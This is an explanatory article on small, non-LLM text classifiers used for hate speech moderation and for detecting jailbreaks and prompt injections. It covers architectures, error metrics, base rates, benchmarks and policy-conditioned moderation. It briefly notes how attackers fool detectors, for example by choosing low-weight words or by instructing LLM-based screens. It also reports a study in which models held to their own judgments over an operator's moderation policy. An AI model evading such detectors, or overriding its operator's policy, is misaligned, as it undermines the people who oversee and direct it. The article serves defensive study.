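# Non-LLM classifiers for content moderation and jailbreak detection: hate speech, bias, deception and encoded text

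## Text classifiers and how their mistakes are counted

Content moderation means checking text, images and video against the rules of the service that carries them. For text, much of the initial screening is done by classifiers, which are programs that score how well a text fits a category, such as hate speech. Social networks run them on users' posts. Chatbots have added a second use. A classifier can check both the requests sent to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and the answers it writes, since either can be harmful.

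Many of these classifiers are small compared with current AI. Some are a list of a few thousand weights that a laptop applies in about a millisecond, and the larger ones are neural networks with a few hundred million adjustable numbers, or parameters. These classifiers are used to detect hate speech, biased or deceptive content, text in disguised characters, and attempts to manipulate a language model, which are called jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides those of the model's operator or user, often hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Researchers separate the two differently. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) gives each its own label, while *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts role-play prompts, a common form of jailbreak,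 as injections.

### Where a classifier sits

A chatbot's detector usually screens prompts before they reach the model. In the setup that Shire and Kim test, the detector receives one string, scores it, and either blocks it or forwards it unchanged. It has no access to earlier messages or to the model's answer. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) describe sending the user a stock reply that the input is unsafe when a prompt is blocked. Shire and Kim point out that blocking is harsher than a refusal by the model. A user can sometimes rephrase after a refusal and get help, but a blocked prompt never reaches the model.

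Classifiers can also check a model's output. Zheng and colleagues note that their method would work on answers as well as prompts. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) places his detector in a layered system with a matching response path that redacts output and restricts which tools the model may call. Other classifiers run after the model has finished. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) score the finished records of agents, meaning LLMs that act through tools such as mail clients and payment services. An alert at that stage comes too late to stop the agent's actions, but it sends the session to a human analyst and lets the owner know that something went wrong.

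How many mistakes a service can tolerate depends heavily on what it does with flagged text. A social platform can remove a flagged post, limit its spread or put it in a moderator's queue. For chatbots, *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) recommends acting at once on confident scores and sending doubtful cases to a person or to an LLM judge, a large language model used to assess whether a text is harmful.

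### From text to score

Every classifier converts a text into numbers and then computes a score from them. The four common families differ mostly in how much of the work they do in the first step.

The simplest is a linear model over n-grams, which are short runs of characters or words. The character 3-grams of "bread" are "bre", "rea" and "ead"; the word 2-grams of "warm fresh bread" are "warm fresh" and "fresh bread". The program keeps a fixed vocabulary of n-grams and records which of them a text contains, often giving more weight to those that are rare in the training texts as a whole (a scheme called TF-IDF). The result is a long list of numbers, x, most of them zero. Training has given each n-gram a weight, positive if it is typical of the target category and negative if it is typical of everything else. The score is the weighted sum plus a constant:

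s = w·x + b

The logistic function then squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For example, a classifier for a harmless category, requests for baking recipes, might give "bake" a weight of 1.8, "oven" a weight of 1.2 and all other words a weight of 0, with b = −2.0. The text "bake it in the oven" then has s = 1.8 + 1.2 − 2.0 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. A text with neither word has s = −2.0, and p is about 0.12.

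Corll's detector is a model of this kind, with at most 15,000 features, all of them runs of three to five characters. Its weights are set by a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary so as to leave a wide gap between the two classes. The detector flags any text that scores above s = 0 and applies the logistic function only when another component needs something like a probability. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares three such models, which use roughly 5,000 to 20,000 features plus eight simple measurements, such as the share of capital letters and of punctuation. One advantage of these models is that each weight belongs to a visible string, so a person can look up what the model has learned. Corll did so and found that models trained on loosely matched data relied on fragments of words like "secret" and "password",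 which mark talk about sensitive things whether or not the text attempts to take over a model.

A second family of classifiers applies decision trees to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. An encoder produces the embedding. This is a neural network, such as BERT, that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers without generating any text. In the pipeline of Ahmed and colleagues, an encoder with 33 million parameters produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), averages the vectors, and scales the average to length 1, which leaves 384 numbers. A decision tree then applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single numbers in that list, for instance whether the 40th is above 0.02, and ends at a leaf that holds an estimate of harm. A single tree is crude, so a random forest trains hundreds of trees on random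 samples of the training texts and averages their estimates. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and their outputs are added together.

On the test set of Ahmed and colleagues, the best boosted trees reached an AUC (a measure of ranking in which 1 is perfect, defined below) of 0.990, and a plain logistic regression on the same 384 numbers reached 0.984. The encoder's output evidently already separated most of the examples by class. The encoder also took 35 of the 38 milliseconds that the fastest tree model needed. Trees can also be trained on other inputs, such as the n-gram counts that Majhi and colleagues use.

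Small recurrent and convolutional networks were the standard neural approach to hate speech detection before BERT. *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (Mishra, Thakur and Mamidi, 2026) describes both types, which start by replacing each word with a vector. A convolutional network then slides filters along the text, each of which responds to a pattern within a window of a few words. A pooling step condenses the responses, typically by keeping the strongest, and a final layer converts the result into a score. A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a running state at each one. In the widely used LSTM version, "gates" control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add, so a word early in a sentence can still affect the state at the end. A bidirectional LSTM also reads the text from end to beginning.

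These networks can be very small. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (2025), a study of sarcasm and hate speech, used a combined convolutional and LSTM model with 70,000 parameters, about a thousandth the size of a compact BERT. Such networks are still used on sequences of things other than words. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues test is a recurrent network whose input is an agent's sequence of tool calls.

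The last family is the fine-tuned encoder. The encoder first learns general knowledge of language by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. Its parameters are then adjusted for the task by training on labeled examples, instead of staying fixed while the encoder supplies embeddings. A mechanism called attention lets each token's vector draw on every other token in the text, at any distance. A small output layer then computes a score from either the vector for a marker added at the start of the text or an average over all tokens. In a two-stage variant, Zheng and colleagues first train the encoder so that safe texts and each kind of unsafe text form separate clusters, then train a small classifier on the resulting 768 numbers.

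Encoders can read only a limited length of text. Zheng and colleagues' model cuts off anything past 512 tokens, while most of the encoders Datta and Rajasekar tested accept 8,192. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has 66 million parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT's base version. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025), a comparison of hate speech detectors, reports that DistilBERT is about 60% faster than BERT and keeps over 95% of its performance.

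The table collects some typical sizes and speeds, with an LLM judge for comparison.

| Classifier | Source | Size | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, character n-grams | Corll | up to 15,000 features | 0.13 ms (median) |
| Linear, word n-grams | Majhi and colleagues | about 15,000 features | 3.4 ms |
| Boosted trees over embeddings | Ahmed and colleagues | 33M-parameter encoder and 500 trees | 38 ms |
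| Random forest over embeddings | Ahmed and colleagues | 33M-parameter encoder and 500 trees | 167 ms |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | Zheng and colleagues | 67M parameters | about 50 ms |
| Larger fine-tuned encoders | Datta and Rajasekar | 234M to 635M parameters | about 20 to 40 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | Datta and Rajasekar | undisclosed | about 800 to 1,150 ms |

The times come from different machines, so small gaps between them mean little. Corll measured a median of 49 ms for the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, while Datta and Rajasekar measured 16 to 21 ms for the same model. *Comparative Efficiency Analysis of Lightweight Transformer Models* (2026) reports 2.7 ms for DistilBERT on cyberbullying posts, far below the 50 ms in the table. A model with a smaller file isn't always faster. In the same comparison, ALBERT took 6.2 ms, more than twice as long as DistilBERT,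 although it takes up only 45 MB to DistilBERT's 255 MB because its layers share one set of weights. Ahmed and colleagues' logistic regression took 53 ms on average from end to end, but the slowest one percent of requests took over 325 ms.

The large gaps in speed and cost are safer to rely on. A well-built linear model is often a hundred times faster than an encoder, and the encoders in Datta and Rajasekar's tests were some 20 to 60 times faster than GPT-4o. Slower models also cost more to run. At December 2025 cloud prices, Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests cost $0.17 with a linear model, $7.68 with a fine-tuned encoder and $13.54 with a two-billion-parameter language model adapted to the same job.

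Classifier families that need more compute are not always much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that a fine-tuned BERT clearly beat every other combination tested on known jailbreaks. But when Majhi and colleagues tested a linear model and a fine-tuned encoder on prompts from the same sources as the training data, the two performed about equally well. The differences between families are much larger on new sources and disguised text.

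### What makes a classifier non-LLM

All four families are non-LLM classifiers, meaning that they generate nothing and cannot be given instructions in words. Corll calls the second property "non-promptable" and treats it as a security requirement. A detector that follows instructions can take them from the text it is screening, so using one as the first screen gives an attacker another system to manipulate. A linear model processes a sentence asking for a low score as more n-grams. Such models are not necessarily hard to fool, since an attacker can still pick words that carry low weights. Corll does not object to using LLM judges at a later stage, where they handle only the few cases that the first screen leaves unresolved.

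A model's size does not determine whether it is a non-LLM classifier. The largest encoder that Datta and Rajasekar test is a non-LLM classifier with 635 million parameters. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a generative model that *From BERT to Qwen* uses for hate speech detection, counts as an LLM even though it has only 500 million.

An operator can give an LLM judge a new rule as a paragraph of text, but a non-LLM classifier can't follow instructions, so it needs labeled examples and another round of training. Zheng and colleagues list this among the limits of their filter, since a developer who wants to screen out an extra topic has no way to specify it. LLM judges are slower, however, and *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes this trade-off in live systems.

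It is unclear whether activation probes count as non-LLM classifiers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activity of a large language model as input instead of text. *AlignTree* (2025), for example, trains SVMs on a model's hidden layers. The probe doesn't generate text or follow instructions, but its input comes from a model that does both.

### Counting mistakes

The system flags a text when its score is above a set threshold. It can be wrong by missing a harmful text or by flagging a harmless one. Corll tested his detector on 524 texts, 248 of them attacks and 276 harmless. It caught 238 attacks, missed 10, and raised 31 false alarms.

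Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 238 of 248, or 96.0%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 31 of 276, or 11.2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 238 of 269, or 88.5%. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but the false positive rate is calculated over all harmless texts and precision over all flagged texts.

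None of these numbers is very informative alone. Corll also ran 75 hand-written search patterns on the same kind of test and got a precision of 99.2% but a recall of only 14.1%. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, however low its precision. Many papers therefore report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The patterns have an F1 of 0.247, and the linear model has 0.921.

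Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the recall, or both. Shire and Kim choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on labeled examples set aside for choosing it. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. A service that puts its ordinary users first may instead fix the false positive rate, say at 1%, and accept the resulting recall.

A score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, even though it is a common default threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times with identical settings and different random starting points, and the best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The scale of the scores changed between runs, while performance stayed almost the same. Default thresholds can do worse on unfamiliar data. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pools several collections of prompt injections that differ from the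 detectors' training data. Both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of these attacks at their default settings.

AUC measures a classifier's performance without picking a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

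AUC measures ranking across all thresholds and gives equal weight to those no service would use. A filter that must let nearly all harmless traffic through needs a very low false positive rate, and a classifier with a good overall ranking may still be useless at that rate. *From Detection to Decision* measured recall at a false positive rate of 1% and found between 0.9% and 12.5%, depending on the detector. It concluded that none of the detectors could be trusted to block prompts on its own under those conditions. The test mixture was deliberately difficult, so the numbers are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they show how far a ranking can be from providing a usable threshold.

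### When attacks are rare

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful texts in the traffic.

If a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, it catches 950 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Of the 10,940 alarms in total, 950 are correct, so the precision is 8.7%. On a test set with as many attacks as harmless prompts, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 99%.

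Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula. With base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, precision can be raised substantially only by lowering F. Perfect recall would lift the precision in the example only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of what it was. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a milder example with 1,000 attacks among 100,000 interactions. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the classifier produces 900 hits and 990 false alarms, for a precision of 47.6%. If attacks became ten times rarer, the false positive rate would also have to fall tenfold to keep precision near that level.

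Published precision figures mostly come from test sets in which attacks are much more common than in real traffic. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Their own detector had an AUC of 0.879, which looks respectable, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

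The same arithmetic applies to classifiers with very good test results. Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 93.6% for their logistic regression, on a test set in which over half the prompts are harmful. Its recall is 94.7% and its false positive rate is 5.4%. Among a million prompts containing 1,000 attacks, it would catch 947 attacks and raise about 53,900 false alarms, so its precision would be 1.7%. (Their false-positive figures are rough. They report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.03 with their best model, but the precision they give for it at a threshold of 0.25 implies that some did.) Shire and Kim's best encoder flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts from familiar sources. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, its precision could not exceed about 7.5%, even if it caught every attack.

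A classifier with a precision of 8.7% can still be useful if its alarms lead to a further check. In the first example, it flags 10,940 of a million prompts, including 95% of the attacks, so a slower and more careful check only has to handle about 1% of the traffic. But if each alarm blocks a user outright, 9,990 people with harmless requests are turned away to stop 950 attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same distinction for fraud, where many more false alarms can be justified if an alarm leads to a call back to the customer before a large transfer than if it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at the points where an attacker stands to gain, such as the transfer itself, because attacks make up a larger share of the activity there.

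Operators rarely know their base rate, so the paper advises giving precision for a range of plausible values. That range doesn't account for changes in the false positive rate, which the formula treats as fixed but which depends on what the harmless texts are like. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only how many of the harmless sessions closely resembled attacks, precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7%.

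## Hate speech and toxicity

Hate speech has no settled definition, so whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on the definition used. A platform's rule, the United Nations' working definition and a dataset's labeling guide can lead to different labels for the same post.

### Three definitions

Facebook, Instagram and Threads share one rule, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*. It covers direct attacks on people, not concepts or institutions, based on race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Age is protected only in combination with another of these characteristics. The rule protects migrants and refugees only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to animals or hopes that they die. It also protects the other groups from insults, calls for exclusion and targeted cursing. The rule has many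 exceptions. For example, users may curse at a gender after a romantic break-up, argue for keeping one sex out of certain military or teaching jobs, and repeat a slur to condemn it.

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech more widely, as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. Its list of identity factors is open-ended. This is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal one. That law prohibits a narrower category, incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

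The third definition comes from *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test set for hate speech classifiers. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected groups follow equality law in Britain, the United States and the EU, so they include groups defined by age, pregnancy or familial status.

Insulting old people for being old is therefore hate speech in HateCheck but not under Meta's rule. "I hate immigrants" is one of HateCheck's plainest hateful cases, but it would probably stay up on Facebook because Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks. Meta has also dropped "I hate" from its list of examples of contempt.

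Even one company can apply several definitions of hate speech. The advertising version of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs in any context, including contexts in which the company allows them in ordinary posts. Meta also lists at least 25 versions of the rule for posts, dated between May 2018 and February 2024.

### Toxicity, offensive language and harmful requests

Toxicity is mostly about how something is said. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used Perspective classifier, calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. A comment can be toxic without being hateful, such as "You make me sick" written to one person, or hateful without using a rude word, such as a calm statement that some ethnic group belongs in a zoo.

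Many datasets treat offensive language as a category between hate speech and normal text. HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, has three labels. According to *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026), hate speech attacks or excludes a protected group, offensive posts contain profanity or insults that don't demean such a group, and the rest are normal.

A request for harmful help differs from hate speech because the harm lies in what a chatbot's answer would let someone do. The request can be polite and target nobody. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hateful post may use no hateful words, so a hate speech classifier has a better chance of catching the answer than the prompt. Conversely, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoPE* that classifiers made to protect chatbots, such as Meta's Llama Guard, may be a poor fit for users' posts.

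Researchers often ignore these distinctions. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers repeatedly set out to study hate speech or political incivility but measured toxicity instead. On tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective's toxicity scores matched human judgments of incivility poorly, with an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold.

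### From votes to labels

Most labels come from people. A project typically writes a guide, has several annotators read each text and keeps the majority's answer. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how common each label is. If two annotators agree on 90% of texts, but each calls 90% harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ is only 0.44.

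Five trained annotators read each HateCheck case and agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.93). But Röttger and colleagues wrote the cases to be clear. They left out humor because the people they consulted disagreed about when a joke is hateful, and they dropped the few cases on which annotators split. They note that annotators disagreed substantially on an earlier test set drawn from real social media posts.

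Some projects now use an LLM as the annotator. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel 7,838 human-labeled texts, and its labels differed from the human ones on 13.6% of them. It labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Agreement also varied with the group a text was about. The model's F1 against the human labels was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about Asian people.

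Labeling posts by majority vote discards how close the vote was. If all five annotators call one post hateful and three of the five call another hateful, both posts get the same label, and a classifier trained on those labels learns to treat them alike. Training on the share of votes, 1.0 and 0.6, would keep the difference but not why the annotators disagreed. The two dissenters may have misread the second post, or they may be the only annotators who belong to the group it mentions and recognize a joke that the group tells about itself.

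Hartmann and colleagues argue for recording disagreement between annotators by annotator identity and target group, and for scores that reflect how much people agree. A Perspective score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object, because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Perspective's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it seemed to be either. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders can measure the classifier's biases but not trace them to a cause.

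### HateCheck and the hard cases

It is hard to tell from an overall test score which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong. HateCheck was an early attempt to identify these errors. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 abilities they might test, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of organizations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write unambiguous cases. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people.

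In December 2020 and January 2021 they tested four systems. Two were BERT encoders they had fine-tuned on different sets of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The other two were commercial systems, SiftNinja and Perspective, whose "identity attack" score they used. The table gives the percentage of cases each system got right.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | BERT (25k tweets) | BERT (100k tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
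|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit strong dislike of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implied hate | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slur used as an attack | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated praise ("[group] lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
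| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Swearing at nobody | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All 29 tests | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The bottom row makes three of the systems look better than they are, because 68.8% of the cases are hateful. A program that flagged everything would have beaten both BERT models. SiftNinja did well on negated hate and counter-speech mainly because it flagged so few cases.

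In the two rows on negation, Perspective caught 96.4% of the hateful negations but passed only 3.8% of the harmless ones. It evidently flagged nearly every sentence that combined a group's name with words about death or worthlessness, so its high score on hateful negations doesn't mean that it could interpret negation. Perspective fails on counter-speech in the same way, since a person who quotes an insult to object to it repeats all of its words.

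The models' accuracy on slurs depended heavily on the word. The first BERT model correctly classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of one slur and none of the reclaimed uses of three others. The models did not have this problem with ordinary swearing, presumably because the training tweets contained many harmless examples. Röttger and colleagues also point to the training data, since the two BERT models share an architecture but fail on different tests. Only about 5% of the tweets in each training set were hateful.

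HateCheck can reveal specific weaknesses in a classifier, but passing its tests doesn't show that the classifier works well, because the cases average nine words, have no surrounding conversation, and are much less varied than real hate speech. The cases are also hard to adapt to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits the tests on reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

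### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Detectors still make the old mistakes in newer tests, though less uniformly. Becker and colleagues tested current versions of several detectors on hateful and harmless texts written by LLMs, and on posts written by people. TweetHate, Detoxify and BERT-HateXplain are fine-tuned encoders. OpenAI and Google run the other two as online services. The figures are F1 scores.

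| Detector | LLM-written text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| Perspective | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| Detoxify (unbiased version) | 0.811 | 0.593 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.722 | 0.472 |

All five did much worse on human writing, which is most of what a social platform has to screen. Some of the gap may come from different shares of hateful texts in the two datasets, since F1, like precision, depends on that share. This may also help explain the finding that text from GPT-4 is harder to classify than text from the older GPT-3.5. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful but only 30% of the GPT-4 texts were, which by itself would lower F1 for GPT-4.

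Becker and colleagues also found a cluster of false alarms on texts containing the word "gay", including one by a writer who was glad to be gay. Among texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful and 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. The problem did not appear when they used the original study's results, so they attribute it to their choice of thresholds.

LLMs are not clearly better at this task than encoders. Badhe and Tiwari gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google, HateXplain's definitions and asked it to sort 500 posts. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 58.9%, while published results for BERT models fine-tuned on the dataset range from 67.4% to 68.7%. Of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, Gemini labeled 40.9% as hate speech, Gemma 4 labeled 48.9%, and GLM-5.2 labeled 54.7%. On a second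 dataset, Social Bias Frames, Gemini beat the published BERT results without fine-tuning. Both comparisons with BERT are approximate because the BERT figures come from larger test sets. None of the three LLMs is among the strongest available in late 2026.

A fine-tuned encoder has a clear advantage in such tests because it has been trained on thousands of decisions by the dataset's annotators and can learn habits that the written definitions leave out. This helps it classify other posts from the same dataset, but not necessarily posts from a platform where people judge content differently.

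Implied hate remains difficult for LLMs too. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of HateCheck for Southeast Asian languages, models with no extra training for the task classified hateful sentences in Tamil. Gemini recognized 99% of direct threats and 93% of implied insults, compared with 88% and 79% for OpenAI's o3 and 77% and 29% for DeepSeek. These figures cover only hateful sentences, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Hostility presented as a reasoned argument is harder still. Becker and colleagues cite *SoftHateBench* (2026), where many systems that catch explicit hate failed on versions written as arguments that stay within a platform's rules.

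### Perspective and its successors

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after a collaboration with Wikimedia. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to test their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

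When the same classifier filters a model's training data and later grades its output, the grades can't reveal the classifier's mistakes. For example, if the classifier wrongly labels a community's slang as toxic, the filter removes that slang from the training data, and the model then scores better because it uses the slang less.

Perspective also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. Papers that used Perspective in different years may therefore not be comparable, even if they used the same threshold.

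According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. To keep some record of the service, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

Perspective has no obvious replacement. Detoxify is open source, but its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free and scores thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind the default name, much as Jigsaw did. Some forums have moved to general LLMs. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply says that customers now use an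 LLM-based feature that they can adjust to each community. Perspective lacked that adjustability, though a single reply is thin evidence about users as a whole.

### One classifier, many policies

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines moderation as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P. A conventional classifier takes only C as input, so it learns whatever policy the annotators applied when labeling the training data.

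Changing the threshold makes such a classifier stricter or more lenient, but it can't turn one policy into another. Suppose one forum bans swearing but allows attacks on religions, and a second forum does the opposite. The first needs a post with swearing about the weather to score higher than a politely worded attack on a religion, and the second needs the reverse, so no threshold on a single score can serve both.

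Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, point out that platforms publish different guidelines and that Reddit's communities write their own rules. One of their test sets divides Facebook's hate speech policy alone into 41 labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a dataset of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which change their label when the policy changes.

The main response is to give the model the policy along with the post. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a system that retrieves the relevant passages of a policy and checks whether the text violates them, rather than whether it is hate speech. Its operators can add or remove protection for a particular group without retraining.

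Chakrabarti and colleagues, whose lead authors work at the company Zentropi, trained CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that takes a policy and a text and outputs 0 or 1. Its training data paired the same texts with many conflicting policies, some strict and some permissive, so the correct answer for a text changed with the policy. A model that had learned only what hate speech usually looks like would often be wrong, so the training pushed CoPE to use the policy's wording. On Zentropi's own hate speech test, CoPE reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a public dataset, the three models scored 84%, 84% and 83% respectively.

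This method needs policies clear enough that independent readers would assign nearly the same labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore left out criteria that require guessing an author's intentions. However, Meta's exceptions for reclaimed and quoted slurs apply only where the speaker's intention is clear. A policy without such exceptions is easier to automate but would treat many of HateCheck's hard cases as violations.

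Badhe and Tiwari tried to fill gaps in a moderation policy by having a stronger LLM study the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made on 480 labeled posts. The stronger LLM then wrote about ten extra rules, with exceptions to be checked before violations. On HateXplain, the rules raised macro-F1 from 58.9% to 68.4%, about the level of fine-tuned BERT, and cut the rate of false hate labels on posts that mention protected groups from 40.9% to 16.8%. On Social Bias Frames, macro-F1 also rose, but the rate of false labels increased from 7.4% to 18.5%, though it was measured on only 27 posts. Giving the model a policy to read did not remove the need for annotation, because writing the extra rules took labeled examples.

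Another objection is that a model may stick to its own view instead of following the policy it is given. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, classify posts first without a policy and then with a more permissive or more restrictive one. Under the permissive policy, which removed only explicit dehumanization, Llama reversed 51% of its decisions to remove a post and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the restrictive policy, Llama reversed 48% of its decisions to allow a post and Mistral reversed 58%.

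These figures probably overstate the resistance. For each model, the posts counted as conflicts with the two policies add up to exactly 100% of the sample, so the count seems to include every post that the model had removed, even those that the permissive policy would also remove and for which keeping the earlier decision was correct. The result is still a reason to test a model on posts where the operator's policy differs from the model's defaults.

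Some designs fall between a fixed classifier and an LLM that follows a written policy. The system in *Case as Judge* compares a post with a library of past decisions and takes a vote among the most similar ones, so moderators can change its policy by editing the library. Mazzoni and Failla tested two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which read rules and past decisions in ordinary language but return only a choice or a score. Past decisions generally helped Jev pick the right rule, but they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

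## Bias in content and bias in the classifier

In this field, "bias" can mean that a text expresses a stereotype or slants the news, or that a classifier makes more mistakes on texts about or by some groups than on others. Researchers train classifiers to detect the first kind of bias, but these classifiers can have the second kind, for instance if they flag every sentence that mentions a mosque.

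### Stereotype detectors

Most stereotype detectors are encoders fine-tuned on labeled sentences, so what they detect depends on the definition behind the labels. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) defines a stereotype as an overgeneralization about a social group that a society widely accepts. In "Asians are good at math", the target group is "Asians", the relation is "are", the attribute is "good at math" and the society might be the United States. The sentence doesn't name the society, so a classifier can only learn the one its annotators had in mind. An anti-stereotype is an overgeneralization that the society does not expect, such as "Football players are weak".

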